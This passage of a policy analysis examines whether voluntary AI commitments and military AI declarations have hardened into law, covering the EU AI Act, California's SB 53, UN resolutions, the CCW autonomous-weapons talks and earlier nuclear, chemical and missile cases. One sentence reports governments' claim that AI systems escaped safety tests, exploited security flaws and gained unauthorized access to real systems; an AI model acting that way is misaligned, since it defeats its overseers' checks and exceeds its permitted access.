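Of all the promises, the one to hold back a dangerous model has been written into law the least. None of the four laws sets a capability level at which a company must stop. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In California, a promise to stop is enforceable only while the company keeps it in its own framework. Legislators found it much easier to require documents and reports, which many companies were already producing.

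### The call by 21 countries for mandatory testing

In September 2026, a group of governments asked for more law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Dutch government published on 22 September. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. Signatories of the Paris Call later cited the statement as groundwork.

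The leaders said that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained access to real systems without authorization. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. In Seoul, companies had agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

The signatories also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. At the UN, they ask member states to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This would revive the shared thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul and, for the first time on either track, have an outside body check compliance.

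The call is still soft law, so it does not oblige even its signatories to pass a testing requirement, and they agreed only to "consider" the new body. Much of the testing duty was already law in the EU countries that signed, so they were partly asking other governments to catch up. The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. A treaty among the 21 signatories could still affect American and Chinese companies that want to sell in their markets, as the EU AI Act already does.

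The United Kingdom may seek a global AI agreement instead. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker one during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He has not yet produced a text to compare with the Seoul commitments.

### General Assembly resolutions on military AI

The military declarations have had a clearer influence at the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* says the resolution built on growing awareness prompted by initiatives outside the UN. The resolution adopted REAIM's broader focus on all military uses of AI, not only autonomous weapons. Without the summits, states might have kept discussing military AI mainly in terms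 of weapons.

The resolutions therefore do well on the causation test, but they do not count as hardening because they are not legally binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does. The table gives the votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, with a dash where a figure is unconfirmed.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | US vote |
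| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79/239 (2024) | 165–2–6 | – | Yes |
| 80/58 (2025) | 166–5–5 | 167 for, 5 against | No |
| Third resolution (2026) | 171 for | – | – |

In 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted against the draft resolution on military AI in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution encouraged states to address the technology's opportunities and risks, including arms races, miscalculation and the spread of the technology to armed groups. It also led to governments' 2025 submissions to the Secretary-General.

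A year later the United States changed its vote from yes to no, and Israel and Burundi also voted against. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's explanation that it feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Resolution 80/58 arranged only a three-day exchange of views and a summary by UN officials.

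The new meeting was nevertheless a step towards a UN process, which the 2024 resolution had not created. The United States could have accepted the text and still objected to where it might lead. The change of administration is the more important explanation, because the new government opposed a UN role in governing AI more generally. Just Security reports that the administration also blocked a plan to discuss emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission, which could then hold only informal talks about its working methods.

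### The June exchange and the structured dialogue

The exchange took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Participants discussed targeting systems such as the American military's Maven, as well as software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many warned that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment and raise the risk of civilian deaths and unintended escalation.

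Participants considered responses as different as a legally binding ban on AI in targeting and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but they did not agree on any. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, though most participants thought further talks would be useful.

A new forum had more support. According to Just Security, most states wanted a universal process at the UN, and many preferred an open-ended working group, which all member states can join. Some suggested starting with narrow subjects, such as how to design responsible systems or build confidence between armed forces. China supported a new UN process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It also called REAIM, which had not invited it, "destructive".

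The First Committee would meet in October, a month before states decided the future of the separate talks on autonomous weapons. The sponsors could act before that decision and risk creating two bodies with overlapping work, or wait and lose a year.

Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the First Committee adopted a third resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 votes in favour, and that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. It does not appear to have created the open-ended working group that many states had requested in Geneva. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December.

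A structured dialogue could grow into a working group, and the rising vote shows that very few states object to talking. But neither body would make law by itself. A working group could recommend a treaty, which states would then have to negotiate and ratify. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade Russia and the United States to take part, since either could then block an outcome it disliked. Such a rule would probably attract more participants but weaken the result, as the talks on autonomous weapons showed three weeks later.

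### The CCW talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW is the only forum discussing military AI that could soon produce a binding text. States can add protocols to the convention, which already has five on particular weapons. In early September 2026 its Dutch-chaired expert group agreed by consensus on a report about autonomous weapons. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Dutch government welcomed the agreement among 128 countries as a significant breakthrough that could lead to global rules.

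Reaching agreement meant weakening the text. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the final 15 hours of the talks and removed a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way.

The deletion is revealing because the Political Declaration already calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance", and an army tests a weapon largely to find out whether it is predictable and reliable. Although the United States wrote that declaration under a previous administration, the episode suggests that a government's endorsement of a voluntary measure is a poor predictor of whether it will accept a related requirement in a text that might become law.

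#### The Review Conference in November

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that they start negotiating rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting those negotiations.

The members did not launch them. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by the advocacy group Lex International, traces how the mandate became weaker during the week:

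| Stage | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, with support from a clear majority |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
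| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours. Løvold also blames the United States, as do activists quoted by the Associated Press. Lex International campaigns for a treaty, so its account of who was responsible is not neutral. However, the final wording matches its description of a weak mandate. States could still turn the instrument into a binding protocol, but only by consensus.

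Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. Her praise has some merit, because the members did at least agree to work on a single instrument with a target date. But the instrument's legal status is unsettled, which leaves it far short of the treaty most of them wanted.

#### Whether the talks drew on the declarations

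There is little sign that the September report or the November mandate drew on the Political Declaration or REAIM. The CCW discussions had produced their own agreed principles years before the declarations existed. The Dutch government was active in both the CCW talks and REAIM, and the documents overlap on human responsibility and testing, but neither fact shows that the drafters borrowed from the declarations.

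The talks would also have happened without the declarations. A protocol in 2028 would count as turning the declarations into legal obligations only if the negotiators took some of its content from the declarations.

The General Assembly may offer treaty supporters another route, because it can pass resolutions by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports broad backing for the latest one. A majority could also use the Assembly to open treaty negotiations outside the CCW, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join the resulting treaty.

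### National military rules and contracts

No country is known to have passed a law or issued a binding military regulation that takes its content from the Political Declaration or a REAIM text. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a national rule, but it influenced the Declaration rather than the other way around.

Britain's rulebook on dependable AI, which defence organizations have to follow, came out after the declaration. But it puts into practice the ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, eight months before the United States unveiled its declaration, so Britain would very probably have written it anyway.

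Some influence may be hard to trace. An official who attended a REAIM summit may have improved a testing procedure without saying where the idea came from, and the declarations may have helped smaller armies write their first AI policies.

Contracts would be the quickest way to make the military commitments binding. The Pathways to Action invites ministries to write testing requirements into procurement. If a ministry made a supplier keep audit trails as a condition of payment, the supplier would be legally bound to do so from the day it signed, without a treaty or a new statute. Ministries rarely publish such terms, and none is known to have cited the Pathways in a contract.

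A powerful customer can also use a contract to remove a voluntary limit, as the Pentagon tried to do in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Why the frontier laws stop at defence

The laws on frontier AI do not cover most military uses. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armed forces. If someone later uses the same system for a civilian purpose, such as ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

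The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty, and it is broader geographically because countries outside Europe can join. It states that matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". A separate clause lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention is not an example of voluntary promises becoming law either, since negotiations began in 2022, before any of the summits.

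South Korea hosted a REAIM summit and the summit that produced the frontier commitments within four months of each other in 2024, but its AI Basic Act exempts AI used solely for national defence or security. California's SB 53 has no general exemption for models that armed forces buy, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer therefore does not have to plan for the harm that a lawful American military operation might cause with its model.

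The EU's exclusion has a legal basis in the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state, so an internal market regulation was never a promising way to govern armies. The legislators also argued in the Act's recitals that public international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This is reasonable in principle, since armies fight abroad and need rules that their opponents share. But it leaves new rules on military AI to negotiations like those in the CCW, where a single state can block them.

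The Act's civilian duties can still benefit military users. Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to a European defence ministry. Because the model is on the civilian market, the company must evaluate it for severe risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. If the ministry builds a targeting system around the model and uses it only for military purposes, that system falls outside the Act. The Commission can ask the company how it tested the model's ability to assist a cyberattack, but it has no power to ask the ministry how often the targeting system misidentifies a building. A company that built a model solely for the ministry would probably not have these civilian duties at all.

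## Whether voluntary declarations lead to binding rules or replace them

Some scholars and campaigners think soft law prepares governments to accept binding rules, while others think it gives governments an excuse to avoid them. AI offers evidence for both views. Several laws now contain duties like those that companies accepted in Seoul, but the states that met in Geneva could not even agree to "negotiate" rules on autonomous weapons.

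Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that governments and companies choose softer arrangements when these solve a problem better than hard law, which they define as agreements high in obligation, precision and delegation. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, quote Abbott and Snidal's view that soft law is "sometimes designed as a way station to harder legalization" but is often preferable on its own terms. A declaration that never becomes a treaty may therefore have done everything its endorsers wanted.

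### The argument that soft law prepares hard law

In later work, Abbott and Snidal describe how states can begin with a non-binding text and move on to legal commitments. Defenders of the Political Declaration and REAIM reason similarly, though many do not promise an eventual treaty.

Defenders of voluntary texts argue that they build a shared language. Depp called the revised Political Declaration a "blueprint for a growing consensus" on military AI. The UN resolutions support this claim, since they adopted REAIM's focus on all military uses of AI. But governments can agree on a phrase because each understands it differently. One army might let an officer approve a hundred targets an hour while another requires careful thought about each, and both could claim "appropriate human involvement". Defenders can fairly reply that negotiators need some phrase to start from and can narrow its meaning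 later, but this helps only negotiators who already want a rule.

Soft law also lets governments find out what works before they make it compulsory. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar David Trubek and colleagues, who argue that peer review and exchanging good practices build knowledge and trust, and that standards can harden into binding rules once uncertainty falls. Something like this happened with frontier AI, where the California legislators who wrote SB 53 could read a dozen company frameworks and see examples of risk thresholds.

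This kind of learning requires practice that outsiders can observe, but armed forces publish little. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, write that details of why and how to regulate are "consistently missing from the picture". They see value in the UN's open calls for written views, which encourage companies and laboratories to consider how their work could inform the rules. Such calls are useful, but they do not show whether a rule works in an army.

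Reluctant governments may join a soft agreement because they give up little sovereignty by doing so, and then get used to it. The Political Declaration gained over 50 endorsers this way. A sceptic would say that they joined because it was not binding and have no reason to accept a rule that is. Guzman and Meyer (2010) support this objection in *International Soft Law*. They argue that states prefer soft law when they expect to lose more from violations of a binding rule than they would gain from its deterrent effect, or when they doubt that today's rule will suit them later. The second condition clearly applies to armies adopting a technology that changes every few months. Supporters of declarations can answer that uncertainty falls with time and that a later government may be more willing to accept binding rules, though the end of American sponsorship showed that it may also be less willing.

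Finally, a public endorsement is supposed to change what other governments expect, so that a later refusal looks like a retreat. The United States has retreated with few visible consequences, for example when it reportedly helped to weaken the CCW experts' text in September. Support for the UN resolutions grew by only six votes in committee after the United States turned against them. Defenders of declarations could cite this growth as evidence that expectations have changed elsewhere, but most of the governments voting in favor already supported the resolutions.

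### The argument that soft law replaces hard law

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons are most concerned about delay. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, as saying that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Critics of soft law add that voluntary declarations make such delays more likely.

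One reason declarations might replace binding rules is that a government that has endorsed one can tell voters it is already acting, which relieves the pressure to do more. Critics have a similar worry about company pledges. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. President Trump's praise for the companies' "self-policing" in September 2026 suggests that some politicians see pledges as an alternative to law.

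Voluntary pledges on frontier AI did not stop legislators in Brussels, Seoul, Sacramento or Albany from regulating it. The companies that made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 said they intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. On the military side, the CCW talks had been stuck for years before the United States wrote its declaration, so the declaration cannot have caused the original deadlock. Critics have a stronger case when they say it gave opponents of a treaty an alternative to offer, as the United States did in its 2025 submission to the UN.

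Critics also say that soft law lets leading powers set weak terms. Depp supports the Political Declaration but offers good evidence for this charge, writing that the United States was setting out its softer approach of "responsible use" ahead of UN discussions about autonomous weapons, including proposals to ban them. A campaigner could call this an attempt to pre-empt those discussions. The charge fits REAIM less well, because the Netherlands and South Korea led it and its 2026 text was too demanding for Washington. Even a weak standard may improve an army that has none, provided governments do not treat it as final.

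The last complaint is that voluntary processes split effort between forums. Just Security warns of scattered effort on military AI and of fatigue among diplomats, who have also had to follow UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. Governments can exploit the confusion by forum shopping, taking an issue wherever they expect the best result. In June 2026 Russia proposed holding the talks on military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus and whose formal meetings the United States had already blocked with its objections. Just Security suggests the proposal may have been "mischievous", since Russia knew the United States would probably oppose it.

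Relying on one forum has its own risks. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session of November's CCW conference over the European Union's right to speak, and that members then spent the whole week meeting informally. He also said that the states keenest on a treaty are increasingly prepared to negotiate elsewhere. They could get around the deadlock by following the Oslo Process, in which states agreed to ban cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China.

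Shaffer and Pollack explain when each argument is likely to hold. If powerful states broadly agree, they can use soft law and hard law to reinforce one another. If those states disagree about who should bear the costs, they are more likely to use one kind of law against the other. In a later article on international security, Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found that governments and other groups had used soft-law statements about humanitarian intervention to undermine older rules on the use of force. The military AI declarations have not undermined humanitarian law in this way, because they repeat the duty to obey it. They are more likely to do harm by making new rules seem less urgent.

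### Three earlier cases

#### Nuclear accidents

In January 1985 the IAEA issued voluntary advice for neighbouring countries on accidents that might send radioactive material across a border. The *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* recommended that governments agree on which accidents to report, name contact points available around the clock, and plan their responses together.

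Fifteen months later, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The IAEA's board called for two conventions, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on assistance. Experts from 62 countries drafted both in under four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) opened for signature on 26 September. Watanabe reports in *Multilateral conventions* that it entered into force a month later.

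The notification convention reuses much of the guidelines. Both concern releases that could cross a border and have "radiological safety significance". After an accident, parties to the convention must supply eight kinds of information. Seven of these, including weather conditions, monitoring results and protective measures, have at least a partial counterpart in the guidelines. The negotiators added a legal duty to notify and gave the IAEA the job of passing on warnings. They also let a party take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, although a state may opt out of this when it joins. They left out most of the guidelines' advice on joint planning and exercises.

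The guidelines supplied text for the conventions and saved time, but it was Chernobyl that made governments willing to be bound. The American expert told the drafting meeting that the United States had made a proposal in 1981 and that the international community had not been ready for such conventions until the previous few months. Austria's expert said that turning the guidelines into draft conventions had taken considerable political will.

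The negotiators did not extend the duty to notify to nuclear weapons. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention, even implicit, of activities associated with them. The compromise was a clause under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not cover. All five nuclear powers then said they would do so voluntarily. Sweden's expert accepted the compromise very reluctantly and expected the public to ask why the text contained no clear obligation.

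Voluntary recommendations can lead to binding rules without a disaster. Watanabe describes how in 1972 the IAEA issued recommendations on guarding nuclear material, in 1975 a treaty review conference recognized the possibility of a convention, and in 1979 states adopted one. That took seven years, compared with less than two for accident notification.

#### Hazardous chemicals

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme adopted the related London Guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. Ku and Diehl (2009), in *International Law*, cite the pesticide code as an example of the newer forms of law that tend to build on each other.

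In 1989 the two agencies added a procedure called prior informed consent. They circulated information on chemicals that some countries had banned or severely restricted. Importing governments then said whether they would accept each chemical, and exporting countries were to respect the answer. Officials ran this voluntary system for years before treaty negotiations began in 1996.

The Rotterdam Convention, adopted in September 1998 and in force since 2004, made the consent procedure binding on its parties. Its preamble names the voluntary procedure and the London Guidelines, and its first list included 27 chemicals carried over from the earlier system. These links make it the clearest example, among the three cases, of voluntary rules becoming binding. Governments also knew that the procedure worked, which the nuclear experts of 1986 could not say of theirs.

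#### Missile exports

The United States and six allied governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987. It now has 35 members. Under its guidelines, members should normally refuse to export complete rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and the regime has no treaty, inspectors or penalties.

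The members have kept and used this flexibility. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would no longer subject drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour to the strictest presumption against exports, although the other members had not agreed to change the rules.

The regime has still led to laws in its member countries. The European Union includes the regime's control list in its binding export rules, and a 1990 American statute provides for sanctions on foreign companies that trade improperly in the listed equipment. A missile manufacturer can therefore face legal penalties for breaking rules that its government follows only by voluntary agreement with other governments.

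### What separated the cases

| Subject | Voluntary text | Binding agreement between states | Who carries the main duty | Who benefits most directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear accidents | IAEA guidelines, 1985 | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | States with nuclear facilities | States that fallout could reach, including those with facilities |
| Hazardous chemicals | London Guidelines, 1987 | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | Exporting and importing states | Importing states |
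| Missile exports | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | None | States able to supply missiles | States that fear the spread of missiles |

The duties that became law required fairly little of governments, and most could expect to gain from them. A country with reactors might have to warn its neighbours of an accident, but it might also need such a warning from them. Chemical exporters gave up little, since an importing country could already ban a product at its own border.

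Missiles divided states more sharply. The regime's members wanted to keep certain weapons from other countries while some kept their own. They would have had to persuade the countries they were trying to restrict to join a treaty for all states, and those countries would probably have asked for disarmament or technology in return. Russia proposed a wider missile control system in 1999, but the Hague Code of Conduct, the broader agreement that followed in 2002, was also voluntary.

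The nuclear weapons clause of 1986 is the best evidence that who bears the burden of a duty affects whether it becomes binding. Meeting after a nuclear disaster, the same experts made one reporting duty binding but left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. A duty to report weapons accidents would have fallen on only a few nuclear powers, which considered it a matter of national security.

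Permanent institutions probably helped too. The IAEA, UNEP and the FAO had staff who could maintain the voluntary arrangements and support the conventions, while the missile regime has no secretariat. But the lack of a secretariat cannot be decisive, because the regime's members could have created one if they had wanted a treaty.

These few cases better support the view that voluntary texts prepare the way for binding rules than the view that they replace them. Negotiators took wording from a voluntary text in one case and a tested procedure in another. Even the missile regime is weak evidence of replacement, because in 1987 there was no widely supported treaty for it to displace. But voluntary texts did not overcome the objections of states that would have borne most of the burden. The military AI declarations face the same difficulty, since the armies with the most advanced AI would have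 the most to give up under binding rules.

### Why only the frontier track produced laws

**A single legislature can regulate companies.** But armed forces answer to their own governments, which have reason to avoid restrictions that their adversaries do not share. If this difference explains the result, laws should appear wherever a legislature has power over developers or their market, without waiting for an international agreement. Such laws have appeared in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea. The missile regime also fits this explanation, because states were not legally bound to each other but their exporters acquired legal duties.

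However, legislatures can also bind their own armies, so regulation depends on their willingness to act as well as their power to do so. In 2005 the US Congress limited the interrogation methods the Pentagon could use on detainees, without asking other countries to do the same. South Korea's legislators chose to exempt military AI. Congress also has authority over most of the leading AI companies, yet by early December 2026 it had not passed a law like California's.

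**Military secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether states follow a rule.** Governments may refuse to be bound if they can't tell whether others comply. If this explanation is right, governments would keep secret activities out of binding agreements, and they would accept rules that reveal little more readily than rules that require inspections. France's expert said in 1986 that states implicitly kept the right to withhold accident information if releasing it would endanger national security.

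Secrecy helps explain why checking armies is difficult, but it is a much weaker explanation for why governments reject duties they could meet without revealing secrets, such as publishing their procedure for legal reviews. The Early Notification Convention covers military reactors, since its scope includes any reactor "wherever located". Austria's expert noted that the only military nuclear activities it left out were weapons and weapons tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further and provides for international inspections of military sites. Companies also have secrets, including their model weights and unreleased systems, so the EU has them report to a regulator in confidence.

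**Great powers do not want to restrict themselves while their rivals advance.** This explanation predicts deadlock wherever the United States, China and Russia would all have to accept a limit, and it fits the CCW talks well. Deen reports that the strongest resistance to a treaty came mostly from the United States and Russia. China publicly supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but Just Security expects it to be cautious about limits on its military advantages.

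Rivalry alone is not enough to prevent law, since it did not prevent the frontier AI laws. The United States and China also compete over general-purpose models, and in Geneva China accused the absent Americans of weak oversight of their AI companies. California legislated anyway, although many leading developers are based there. Rivalry between the largest powers also does not fully explain why the 45 endorsers of the Pathways to Action, most of them smaller countries, have not made its measures binding on themselves. They may worry about falling behind Russia or about working with American forces, but they could still require audit trails.

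The public has put more pressure on governments about civilian AI than about military AI. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots, while few have seen a military targeting system. If this pressure determines whether voluntary declarations lead to binding rules, those rules should follow visible harm or sudden public attention. In 1986, after Chernobyl, the drafters working on the nuclear accident conventions repeatedly mentioned public opinion.

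The timing fits AI less well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, though the rules for general-purpose models came later. The campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013, long before most campaigns about frontier AI. The harm from military technology is also visible. Deen quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying drones caused most of this year's casualties in Ukraine. People still steer many of those drones, so the public may not connect the deaths with AI. Even strong public pressure has limits, since the outcry after Chernobyl did not produce a binding duty on nuclear weapons.

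A single legislature's power to act alone best explains why the frontier laws could pass without a global agreement. Rivalry seems to be the main reason the leading military powers resist a treaty, and secrecy and weaker public pressure make it easier for them to keep resisting. However, the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements show that governments can accept legal duties about secret activities.

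The next two years should test these explanations better. CCW members plan to work on an instrument until 2028, and the governments that want a treaty may negotiate elsewhere if that fails. If those governments then adopt binding rules for their own armies, rivalry between the great powers will look like the main obstacle to a wider agreement. If they also decline to bind themselves, the more likely explanation will be that most governments want to keep their freedom to use military AI.
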